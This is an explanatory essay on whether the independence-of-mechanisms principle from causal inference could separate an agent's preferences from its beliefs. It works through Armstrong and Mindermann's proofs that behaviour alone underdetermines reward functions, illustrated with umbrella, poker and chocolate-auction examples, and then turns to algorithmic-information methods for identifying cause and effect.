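# Separating an agent's preferences from its beliefs using independence of mechanisms

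## The question and the ideas it needs

Someone who leaves home on a grey morning without an umbrella may expect no rain, or may expect rain and not mind getting wet. An observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which, because behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and what it believes. The same is true of much of what people, animals and machines do. One possible way to separate preferences from beliefs comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out what causes what. Researchers there rely on the principle of independence of mechanisms, which holds that separate causal processes do not influence one another and that knowing one gives no information about the others. If an agent's preferences and beliefs come from separate processes in this sense, a correct account of the agent should divide into two unrelated parts. In a wrong account, the two parts might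 match more closely than independent processes would.

The difficulty has an older form in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of behaviourism, which also uses rain as an example, says that if a person would behave the same way whether they believed it was raining or thought the sun was bright, nobody has grounds for attributing one belief to them over the other. The umbrella case is a little different because a belief in rain does change what people do if they hate getting wet, but the observer does not know how much this particular person hates it.

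### Two people, one policy

Suppose Ana and Ben both count carrying an umbrella as a loss of 1 point. Ana counts getting soaked as a loss of 10 points, and Ben counts it as a loss of 1.25. They also estimate the chance of rain differently when they look at the sky. Each takes the umbrella only when the expected loss from going without it, which is their estimated chance of rain times their loss from getting soaked, exceeds 1 point.

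| Morning sky | Ana's chance of rain | Ana's expected loss | Ben's chance of rain | Ben's expected loss | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leave it |
| Grey | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Leave it |
| Black | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.125 | Take it |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supplied much of the vocabulary for such cases and proved that preferring simple explanations is not enough to determine which explanation is right. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation and action, and represents what the agent wants. Ana's assigns −1 to carrying the umbrella, −10 to walking without it in the rain and 0 to walking without it in dry weather. (When the numbers are assigned to outcomes instead of steps, the term is *utility*.) Her *beliefs* are the probabilities she assigns to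 states of the world or to the results of her actions. Her *policy* is the rule for what she does in every situation, including on mornings when nobody watched her. The *planner* is a map from reward functions to policies, and it contains her beliefs, her reasoning and her biases.

Because Ana's planner is a map, it also works on reward functions other than hers. If we give it Ben's reward function, the expected loss under a black sky drops to 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, so the resulting policy never takes the umbrella. If we give Ben's planner Ana's reward function, the loss under a grey sky rises to 4, so the policy takes the umbrella on grey days too.

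A planner p and a reward function R form a *decomposition* of the agent's policy π if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π. Ana's pair and Ben's pair both decompose the policy in the table. So does a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs "take it under black skies only", paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. A trivial fit like this is called a *degenerate pair*.

A quantity is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it, apart from changes that make no difference. Doubling every number in Ana's reward function makes no difference, because comparing 1 with 2 gives the same result as comparing 0.5 with 1. Armstrong and Mindermann set rescaling aside because it doesn't change the order of preference. Ana and Ben differ by more than scale, since a soaking is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella for her and 1.25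 times as bad for him. Yet an observer couldn't tell them apart, however many more mornings they watched under these three skies.

A forecast that gave rain an even chance would tell Ana and Ben apart. Ana would face an expected loss of 5 and take the umbrella, while Ben would face an expected loss of 0.625 and leave it. But the observer would have to assume that both believe the forecast and that both weigh each cost by its probability. The second of these is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as rational or valued that cannot be learned from observing behaviour alone.

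### Acting on an inferred reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Typically a researcher records what an agent did in which situation, assumes a rule by which rewards lead to choices, and looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field together with its counterpart in economics. The largest application they know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

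The inferred preferences depend heavily on the assumed rule. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the common ones: optimality, Boltzmann rationality (the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value) and causal entropy maximisation (the agent acts as randomly as its level of success permits). All of them assume that the agent does roughly what it judges best. Economists often add *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

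Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of grey mornings, as Ben thinks, and an analyst assumes that Ana believes this too. When Ana goes out without an umbrella, the analyst concludes that 0.4 times the cost of a soaking must be less than 1, so the cost must be below 2.5. The true cost is 10, and the analyst has mistaken Ana's false belief about rain for a lack of concern about getting wet.

Whether the error does harm depends on how the estimate is used. A machine that only has to imitate Ana needs just her policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that the inferred preferences need not be the real ones for imitation, but must be when the aim depends on the agent's actual preferences. A household assistant working from the analyst's estimate would have no reason to remind Ana about the umbrella, and might book her an outdoor table on a grey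 day, because the estimate treats her mistake as a preference.

On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans give less tidy examples. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a program that assumes people have full knowledge infers that this person likes walks. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may falsely believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies something different about what they want. A third person keeps forgetting a password, and the program infers that their goal is to reset passwords.

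The same two unknowns arise when the agent is a machine. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that a drone with the friendly goal of delivering pizza is still dangerous if its map marks a motorway as the delivery address. Levine asks how much of an agent's goals and beliefs an observer can recover from its behaviour.

The split between beliefs and values matters most for proposals that deliberately treat the two differently. Wei Dai's essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* gives the example of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's scheme for an AI that would extrapolate what an idealised humanity prefers. Such an AI would correct people's wrong beliefs but treat their values with far more respect. It would therefore protect an error if it classified Ana's 0.05 as a value, and "correct" something she cares about if it classified her 10 as a belief.

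### Altitude and temperature

In causal inference, a *mechanism* is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. The standard physical example is the effect of altitude on temperature, which falls by roughly 1 °C for every 100 metres of altitude. Mooij and colleagues, in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), explain that altitude is the cause because lifting a thermometer with a balloon changes its reading, but heating a place does not change its altitude.

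Any table of cities with their altitudes and temperatures combines the distribution of altitudes, p(A), with the mechanism, p(T | A), which gives the temperatures that go with each altitude. Where cities stand depends on rivers, trade and old borders, while how air cools with height depends on physics. Knowing the altitude of every city in a country therefore doesn't help to work out that the air cools by 1 °C per 100 metres, and knowing that rate doesn't help to guess where the cities are. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) restricts the example to cities in one climate zone. This is sensible because latitude also affects temperature, and in Germany, where Mooij and colleagues got their data, all the mountains are in the south.

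*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries probably differ in their distribution of station altitudes, p(A), but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, p(T | A), should be much the same in both. The joint distribution can also be factored the other way, since p(A) p(T | A) = p(T) p(A | T), but p(T) and p(A | T) both change when p(A) changes. For example, a station with an annual average of 6 °C may be a mild one high up or a cold one low down, and which is likelier depends on how many high and low stations the country has.

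Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe *independence of mechanisms* as the general principle that a system's variables come from "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". "Influence" here means that changing one mechanism changes another. Building a new city on a hill, for example, does not alter the physics relating altitude to temperature. "Inform" means that knowing one mechanism helps you work out another. The variables themselves can still be closely related, as altitude and temperature are. Practical methods usually test something narrower. Additive noise models, for instance, treat the effect as a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause.

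The principle of independent mechanisms can fail. Schölkopf's *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) gives the extreme example of a virtual-reality headset that tracks the wearer's head and adjusts the picture to match. The displayed scene then depends on the viewer's position, unlike the furniture in an ordinary room, which stays put when the viewer moves. A person's preferences may sometimes shape their beliefs in a similar way, as when someone who badly wants a picnic talks themselves into expecting a dry afternoon.

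### Shared information

We need a measure of dependence to say that one thing is "no help" in working out another. Ordinary statistical dependence is awkward to use here because it needs a sample, and Ana has only one reward function and one set of beliefs. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, use a measure that applies to single objects.

It starts from *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The string 0101010101010101 has a short recipe: write 01 eight times. The string 1101000110101110, if it came from tossing a coin, probably has no recipe much shorter than itself, so its complexity is about 16 bits. Now take 0010111001010001. Alone, it looks just as patternless and also needs about 16 bits. But it is the coin-toss string with every digit flipped, so a program that prints both needs only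 one set of 16 digits and a brief instruction to flip them. *Algorithmic mutual information* is the saving:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

For these two strings that is 16 + 16 − (16 and a few more), or a little under 16 bits. The formula holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, not on the strings. This constant is negligible for strings of many thousands of digits but could be far larger than the result for 16-digit strings, so the example only illustrates the idea.

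Two long strings can be identical and still share little information. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of two people who each write down the same thousand binary digits of π. The match suggests collusion only to someone who doesn't recognize the digits. A short program can print them, so each string contains little information, and two strings cannot share more information than either contains.

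Schölkopf and von Kügelgen apply the measure to mechanisms, calling two mechanisms independent when the shortest description of one does not help compress the other. Applied work needs proxies for K because no program can compute it for every string. It also needs a threshold for independence, because the mutual information between real objects is never exactly zero. Janzing and Schölkopf leave this threshold open because it depends on the context.

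### The question in two forms

The *reward–planner question* is whether the condition I(p:R) ≈ 0 singles out an agent's true planner p and reward R, up to harmless rescaling, from all the pairs (p, R) that produce its complete policy π, meaning p(R) = π. The planner is not restricted in advance, so the agent may be forgetful, impulsive or perverse.

The *utility–belief question* also assumes that we know how the agent reasons, usually by maximizing expected utility. The agent has probabilities P(s) for the states of the world and a utility U(s,a) for the outcome of action a in state s, and it picks the action with the largest Σ P(s) U(s,a), summed over all states. The question is whether I(P:U) ≈ 0 singles out the true P and U. Ana and Ben differ only in their P and U. Both multiply chances by costs, and on grey mornings both get 0.5, Ana from 0.05 × 10 and Ben from 0.4 × 1.25.

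Since beliefs are one part of the planner, the utility–belief question is the reward–planner question with the rest of the planner held fixed. A condition strong enough to find the true pair among all planners would also find it among expected-utility planners. But a condition that fails to rule out bizarre planners might still help to tell Ana from Ben, because expected utility already excludes those planners. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* gives some reason for caution, however. It reports Vladimir Nesov's observation that one can rewrite a probability function and a utility function as two probability functions, then mix them until it is no longer clear which one represents the beliefs.

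The parts also have to be separate things. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes two agents, one that wants as many bicycles as possible and one that wants as few. If a causal diagram gave each agent's utility its own node, the two nodes would mirror each other logically rather than causally, which would violate independence of mechanisms. The paper therefore defines utilities as functions of the variables in the diagram.

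Nobody appears to have published a method that uses independence of mechanisms to separate a single agent's preferences from its beliefs. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, come close in structure. In their simulated town, a pedestrian's preferences among 24 destinations and beliefs about which of them are open are separate variables in the causal diagram, with independent noise, and combine only in the choice of where to go. But Doering and colleagues train their model on the true beliefs and preferences, which the simulator supplies. They do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal these, and they note that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many states of mind.

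The evidence therefore has to come from related work. Proofs establish what behaviour can and cannot determine, and when independence reveals causal structure, but applying their definitions to an agent's policy takes some further deduction. Benchmarks measure how often the causal methods infer the correct causal direction for pairs whose direction is known, such as altitude and temperature. In simulations, researchers build the agent, so they can compare an inferred preference with the real one. Experiments can test whether human wants and beliefs vary independently, and data on real choices show how much any of these methods can recover when nobody controls what people want or know.

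## Proofs that behaviour does not determine preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer every advantage. The agent moves between a known set of states by choosing from a finite set of actions, and the observer knows how likely each action is to lead to each new state. The observer also knows the agent's complete policy, so watching for longer would add nothing. What remains is to split that policy into a planner and a reward function, which may assign any number from −1 to 1 to each combination of state and action. (Ana's numbers fit this range once we divide them by 10.)

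### Any reward fits any policy

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function, and Ana's umbrella habits are compatible with her hating getting soaked, loving it or not caring about the weather.

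Ana's behaviour does rule out some planners, such as one that leaves the umbrella at home under every reward function. But any planner that can output π does so, by definition, for some reward function, which is the second half of the theorem.

An observer who reasons with probabilities has the same problem. Inferring R from π by Bayes' rule requires P(π | R), the probability of the policy given the reward function. This is a sum over all planners, Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), so the observer must first decide how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be without a further premise, which here would be about the planner.

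Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Apart from harmless rescaling, two reward functions may be indistinguishable because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. An observer who could watch an optimal agent in every possible environment would eventually tell them apart. More environments need not resolve the ambiguity in the first theorem, because a planner that ignores rewards can also include a list of what the agent does in each new environment.

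Fixing the planner in advance helps a lot, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even with a known, slightly noisy planner, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the state alone. Rawat and Rust note that a policy cannot jointly determine rewards, beliefs and how the agent discounts the future. We learn less when we assume less about the agent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if all we know is that an agent learns to do about as well as the best policy, its behaviour reveals only its preferred action in each state.

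In an interview with Filan (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described how he and his colleagues trained a neural network to learn a planner and a reward function together from the behaviour of simulated agents on small grid maps. When they made no assumption about the planner and trained the network only to match behaviour, it found planner and reward pairs that matched. But a perfect planner given the learned reward function earned about zero true reward on average, which Shah said is what one would expect from a random reward function in those environments.

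### How costly a wrong guess can be

The *regret* of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy, measured by the agent's true reward function. Suppose a machine wants to serve Ana but has no idea which reward function is hers. Whatever policy π the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function:

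max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose policy π′ incurs it under reward function R. Under R, the machine's policy falls short of the best policy by some amount a, so it beats π′ by M − a. Under −R the ranking reverses, and the machine's policy falls short of π′ by M − a. Since a and M − a add up to M, at least one of them is M/2 or more, so the machine's regret is at least M/2 under either R or −R.

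If the only choice is whether to take an umbrella, and each option is worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that always hands Ana the umbrella has a regret of 2 if taking it is worth −1 to her and leaving it is worth 1. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, which is exactly half the largest possible regret, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

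Armstrong and Mindermann credit the bound to Everitt and colleagues, who had already proved it in 2017 for a machine that receives its reward signal through a channel with unknown faults. An unknown planner acts like the faulty channel because it distorts the reward function before the observer sees any result. A reviewer of an earlier draft thought this part took little work to transfer and urged Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise simplicity instead. The bound concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how badly a real assistant would do. Anyone who is fairly sure that people dislike being soaked avoids the bound, but only by making an assumption.

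### Three trivial pairs and a mirror image

Most of the planners that the first theorem allows are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out all of them, because several absurd pairs of planner and reward function are very simple. They build these pairs using a *greedy planner*, written p<sub>g</sub>, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function R<sub>π</sub>, which gives 1 to whatever action π prescribes and 0 to every other action. The negative of a planner, −p, does with R what p would do with −R.

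| Pair | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: (p<sub>π</sub>, 0) | Nothing | She follows π regardless of reward |
| Greedy: (p<sub>g</sub>, R<sub>π</sub>) | To do exactly what π prescribes | She picks the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy: (−p<sub>g</sub>, −R<sub>π</sub>) | To avoid doing what π prescribes | She picks the lowest immediate reward |
| Mirror image: (−p, −R) | To carry umbrellas and, above all, to get soaked | She calculates as the real Ana does, then picks the worse option |

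The first three pairs are degenerate because they only restate the policy, in the planner or in the reward function, and contain nothing about rain or comfort.

The mirror image is harder to dismiss because it keeps all of Ana's real structure and reverses the signs. It fits the policy because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The mirror-image Ana chooses the action with the smaller expected gain. Under a black sky, she expects a gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5 from going without the umbrella and 1 from carrying it, so she carries it. Under a grey sky, the expected gains are 0.5 and 1, so she leaves it at home. A machine that accepted this account and tried to give Ana what she wants would send her into storms without an umbrella.

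Opposite reward functions can sometimes explain the same behaviour without such a perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one possible holding of Bob's could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. For this decision the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and in both cases she acts sensibly given her beliefs. An observer who doesn't know those beliefs therefore can't tell from the call which reward function she has.

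Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each version of Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. A reader of the code could tell the two apart only by trusting that a variable named after her chance of winning really represents that chance. Most people would instead watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works in practice for a human Alice, but point out that interpreting a person this way already involves a great many normative assumptions.

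### Why simplicity does not remove them

The proofs measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the programming language. Someone could therefore make Ana's true pair the simplest by inventing a language in which the character 0 stands for that pair and every other pair takes a million characters to write. The proofs have to exclude such rigged languages.

The proofs list some basic operations that a sensible language should express briefly. One applies a planner to a reward function to get a policy. Others turn a policy into the planner that always outputs it, or into the reward function for following it. The rest attach the zero reward function or the greedy planner, or negate both the planner and the reward function in a pair. None of these takes much code in an ordinary language. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares the rewards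 of the available actions and keeps the best.

A language is *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its mirror image, adds at most c bits to its complexity. The proof of Proposition 7 starts with the simplest pair that produces π, whose complexity is m. Converting this pair into the indifferent pair adds at most c bits, so the indifferent pair has complexity at most m + c. Its complexity is also at least m, because it too produces π. The indifferent pair is therefore within c bits of the minimum, and the same reasoning covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

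Proposition 8 compares a pair with its sign-reversed version. Reversing the signs adds at most c bits to the description, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits. This holds for any pair that fits the policy, including the true one.

Both propositions are proved, but how much they show depends on the size of c. Armstrong and Mindermann don't calculate it for any actual language, and say only that it should be a number "that we feel is intuitively low enough". The reviewer who preferred the material on simplicity objected to a similar constant in the earlier draft. If it was large, the set of "simplest" pairs would be enormous, because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, and being in that set would mean little. The objection also applies to the later version, although the operations are so elementary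 that a large c would be surprising.

A degenerate pair can be within c bits of the minimum complexity without being the most probable pair. Suppose the observer halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit of complexity. A pair that is 10 bits longer than another then has about a thousandth of its prior probability. If Ana's true pair were the shortest and the indifferent pair were 10 bits longer, the observer would strongly favour the true pair, and Proposition 7 would still hold. A proof that simplicity leads the observer to a degenerate pair must also show that the true pair's complexity is well above the minimum.

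Changing the measure of simplicity does little to exclude these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count slow programs as more complex. One adds the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair remains simple under both, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair may not, because the planner has to evaluate R<sub>π</sub> once for every available action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy again. The two greedy pairs do remain simple if planners can read the source code of a reward function, because a planner can then recognise the pattern "1 if the action matches π", extract π and run it once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof.

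Limiting the complexity of just one half also fails, since the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has one of the simplest possible planners. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow hybrids. Suppose we divide Ana's mornings by some simple criterion, such as odd and even dates. On odd dates her planner follows π regardless of reward. On even dates it is greedy, and the reward function rewards her for following π. The dividing rule sets how much of the policy each half contains, and neither half contains anything about getting wet. An observer can use a few bits to exclude the original three pairs by name, and can exclude this hybrid too, but other degenerate pairs would remain. The list of exclusions could grow until it amounted to specifying the right answer by hand.

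### The step that remains a conjecture

For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a "reasonable" pair, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity (Conjecture 9). They give three arguments, which they describe as mostly qualitative.

The first argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods. This is an example of *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. A full account of a person would need to specify how large this effect is for each kind of product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. That takes a lot of information, but the policy also contains a lot of information, because it already fixes what the person would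 bid for every product after hearing every number. The argument shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but that pair could still be the least complex one.

Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this, and their second argument is meant to show that the reasonable pair contains information beyond the policy. People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and when Slovic and Tversky presented a well-known gambling puzzle, people differed over the rational answer and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects how people report their own values. Choosing one reasonable pair therefore means choosing whose judgement to follow, and when. This is a fair point about pairs that people would endorse, but it has less force if the aim is to find the pair that actually produced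 the behaviour, since disagreement among the people judging that pair doesn't make it more complicated.

The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Revealed preference, the best-known attempt in economics, assumes that people choose what they want, so it infers the wrong preference whenever someone tries to do something and fails. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative but not proof.

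The earlier draft relied on a formal assumption that information about biases is complex even to someone who knows the policy. The reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, but then found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing and raised the score. The paper, published in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, does not prove the conjecture.

### Bidding for chocolate

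In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes anchoring as formally very close to a taste. For example, a man is bidding for a bar of chocolate in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so his best bid is exactly what the bar is worth to him. He values his favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before describing the bar, the auctioneer mentions an irrelevant number, either 60 or 0. Hearing 60 raises the man's bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. The auctioneer then calls the bar "sweet" if it is milk chocolate and "sour" if it is dark.

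| Auctioneer's words | Bid if he prefers milk | Bid if he prefers dark |
|---|---|---|
| 60, sweet | €50 | €40 |
| 0, sweet | €30 | €20 |
| 60, sour | €40 | €50 |
| 0, sour | €20 | €30 |

Suppose the bids match the first column. One explanation is that the man prefers milk chocolate and the numbers bias him. Another is that he prefers milk chocolate, has no bias and enjoys naming prices close to numbers he has just heard, a pleasure worth €10 to him. Both explanations predict the same bid in every row, but a helpful friend would keep him from hearing numbers if they bias him and make sure he hears them if he enjoys bidding close to them.

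His taste in chocolate is uncertain too. He might prefer dark, but the pleasant sound of "sweet" raises his bids by €10 and the unpleasant sound of "sour" lowers them by €10. He would then bid as if milk were worth €30 + €10 = €40 and dark €40 − €10 = €30, exactly like a man who prefers milk. The effect of the words may also be a bias or a real pleasure, since some people enjoy food more when it has an attractive description. This gives three accounts of his taste: he prefers milk, he prefers dark but the words bias his bids, or he prefers dark but the words change how much he enjoys the chocolate. Each can go with either account of the numbers, so there are six combinations. Singling out one takes log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain.

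Letting the man choose the number himself would not settle the matter. If he enjoys echoing numbers, he might choose 0, so that he can echo it and still bid low. If he knows that numbers bias him, he might choose 40 before bidding on milk, so that the number pulls his bid towards his true valuation. But if he chooses 40, a defender of the first-column man's odd pleasure can still add another, a liking for stating his real valuation when someone asks for a number. That sounds contrived because we assume that people generally want money, use it fairly efficiently and regard the auctioneer's number as irrelevant, and we didn't get these assumptions from the bids. The greedy pair can account for the result of any such experiment, since it rewards the man for whatever he did.

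Asking him has a similar weakness. If he says that he prefers dark chocolate and that silly numbers throw him off, his statement is also behaviour. An observer who believes he is always rational can assume he said it to serve some purpose, as one might assume of a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong nevertheless denies that the theorems make knowledge of other people impossible. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "this effect of anchoring is a bias", would let a machine grasp the categories and then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled for that. Anchoring may resemble a taste more than it resembles other biases, such as hindsight bias, and the brain seems to reuse parts of the emotion of disgust for moral judgements about purity. A machine that learned from a few examples would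 then classify familiar cases correctly but misclassify new ones, however intelligent it was.

### Laws and initial conditions

Critics have objected that the same argument would show that simplicity is useless for separating physical laws from initial conditions, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This problem also has degenerate pairs. The initial conditions might be an empty void, with a single law that E happens, or they might contain all of E, with laws that do nothing. Both pairs are easy to construct from any correct theory, so they are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

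The objection challenges Conjecture 9, not Propositions 7 and 8. Consider a table of the planets' positions on each day for ten thousand years. The shortest program that prints it probably contains their starting positions and the law of gravity. A degenerate theory, under which the table is simply what happens, must still generate the table, and the shortest way is to add a wrapper to that same program. The true theory is then the simplest, and the degenerate one is the true theory plus a few bits. In the same way, the shortest program for a person's policy might run their actual planner on their actual reward function. Every degenerate pair would then contain the true pair, and a search that tried shorter programs first would find the true pair first.

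A reply in support of Armstrong and Mindermann uses the person's biases. A person's true pair determines a *bias function*, B, which gives the amount by which the person falls short of the best possible action in each situation. B must be very intricate for a human being. It is trivial for the degenerate pairs, since the indifferent and greedy pairs have no shortfall anywhere and the anti-greedy pair has a constant loss of 1 at every step. Both π and B can be computed from the true pair, so its complexity must be at least K(π, B), up to a constant. K(π, B) is larger than K(π) if B contains substantial information that π does not.

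This argument settles the matter only if B is unrelated to π. If B is easy to compute from the shortest program for the policy, K(π, B) is hardly larger than K(π), and the true pair may be as short as any other. Critics suggest exactly this, so assuming the opposite begs the question. Nobody has found a simple way to get from human behaviour to human biases, but this is fairly weak evidence against the critics. Nobody has the complete policy of a human being, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that generates a policy. Whether K(π, B) is much larger than K(π) for people remains open.

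Armstrong infers from the paper that any quantity one can extract from a policy in a simple way, such as by principal component analysis, which breaks data down into a few main patterns of variation, will usually be a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. If he is right, separating behaviour into components would not isolate a person's preferences. But his inference follows only if there is no simple way to get from the policy to the true pair, and the two proved propositions do not rule one out.

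The mirror image is a harder problem, because it remains even if the true pair is the simplest of all. Critics reply that any theory has a twin with two changes that cancel out, and that the version without the changes is generally simpler. This reply works for elaborate twins, but a mirror image need not be more elaborate than the original, since a program that looks for the smallest number is as short as one that looks for the largest.

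Physics has mirror images of this kind. Physicists could reverse the sign of electric charge throughout their theories, making electrons positive and protons negative, and every prediction would stay the same. The reversal is harmless because the signs in the laws and in the description of the particles change together. A machine built to help Ana, however, takes the reward function out of the pair, discards her planner and uses a better planner of its own. Without the planners that made them equivalent, R and −R lead to opposite actions. The critics can answer this only by assuming that people tend to pursue what they want and not what they hate. That assumption takes very little information to state, and almost everyone would accept it, but it is normative.

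Physics also needs to separate laws from initial conditions to answer questions about things that did not happen. Under the theory that E happens whatever the initial conditions, publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. Physicists avoid such theories partly because they can observe the same laws acting on many different initial conditions. (Causal inference has a related principle, that an initial state and the law acting on it share no algorithmic information.) In contrast, the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs sees only one planner applied to one reward function, and cannot give Ana's planner Ben's reward function to see what she does.

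The comparison may also fail because the laws of physics probably do stay the same whatever state they act on, whereas people may have no corresponding division. Evolution had no need to build a brain with a separate reward function and planner, and the shortest description of a person's behaviour may consist of many parts, some of which could be described as either wants or habits. Splitting such a person into p and R would be a useful way for an observer to describe them, and several splits might be equally useful. The theorems would still hold, since they concern every pair that fits the policy. But the search for one true pair assumes that a person has one, which neither the proofs nor the objections to them establish.

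## Proofs that independent mechanisms can reveal causal structure

Causal inference also has to divide one observed thing into two parts. We can divide the joint distribution of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, by treating either variable as the cause. Researchers have proved that the independence of the two parts can reveal which variable is the cause, although every proof also needs other assumptions, some of them strong.

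### Why correlation has no direction

Countries with more storks have more human births. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* uses this example and suggests that land area explains it, since large countries have more of both. A correlation can also come from how someone collected the data. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that those with good batteries tend to have broken starter motors, though neither part affects the other. Two things can also cause each other. Warming melts sea ice, and the loss of reflective ice causes further warming.

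Even an analyst who has ruled all this out, and knows that one variable causes the other, cannot tell which is the cause from the data alone. Suppose we rank each weather station from 0 to 1 by how warm it is among stations at the same altitude. The ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every altitude, so they are independent of altitude, and a station's altitude and rank together determine its temperature. This is a complete causal model in which altitude is the cause and the rank represents everything else that affects temperature. But we could also rank each station by altitude among stations with the same temperature, which gives an equally complete model in which temperature is the cause.

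Mooij and colleagues show that this construction works very generally for continuous variables. The two models differ only in what they predict about interventions, such as what would happen to a station's altitude if someone heated the station. An analyst who cannot intervene has to make a further assumption about the mechanisms to choose between them.

### From single objects to mechanisms

Statisticians already use a rule called the causal Markov condition. Once we know a variable's direct causes, we learn nothing more about it from variables that it does not affect. Janzing and Schölkopf extend this rule to single objects, such as texts or genomes. Their *algorithmic Markov condition* applies to a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the object shares no algorithmic information with anything it does not affect.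 They prove that this is equivalent to a statement about total length:

K(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = Σ K(x<sub>j</sub> | shortest description of the direct causes of x<sub>j</sub>)

Here K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input, and the equation holds up to a constant. The shortest description of all the objects together therefore specifies how each one arises from its direct causes.

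Suppose two students base their essays on the same encyclopaedia article. The essays will resemble each other, but once we have the article, one essay should not help compress the other. If both also contain the same page of invented facts, we suspect that one student copied the other or that they shared a second source. Whether a similarity is suspicious depends on what we already know. Janzing and Schölkopf note that the genomes of two strangers share a great deal of information because both are human, so similarity suggests that they are related only if it remains after we take a description of the human genome as given.

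Mechanisms come in through a thought experiment. A source emits values of X with the frequencies P(X), and a machine turns each value into a value of Y with the probabilities P(Y | X). The source and the machine are themselves objects. If nothing links them except the values that pass between them, the condition implies, again up to a constant, that

I(P(cause) : P(effect | cause)) = 0

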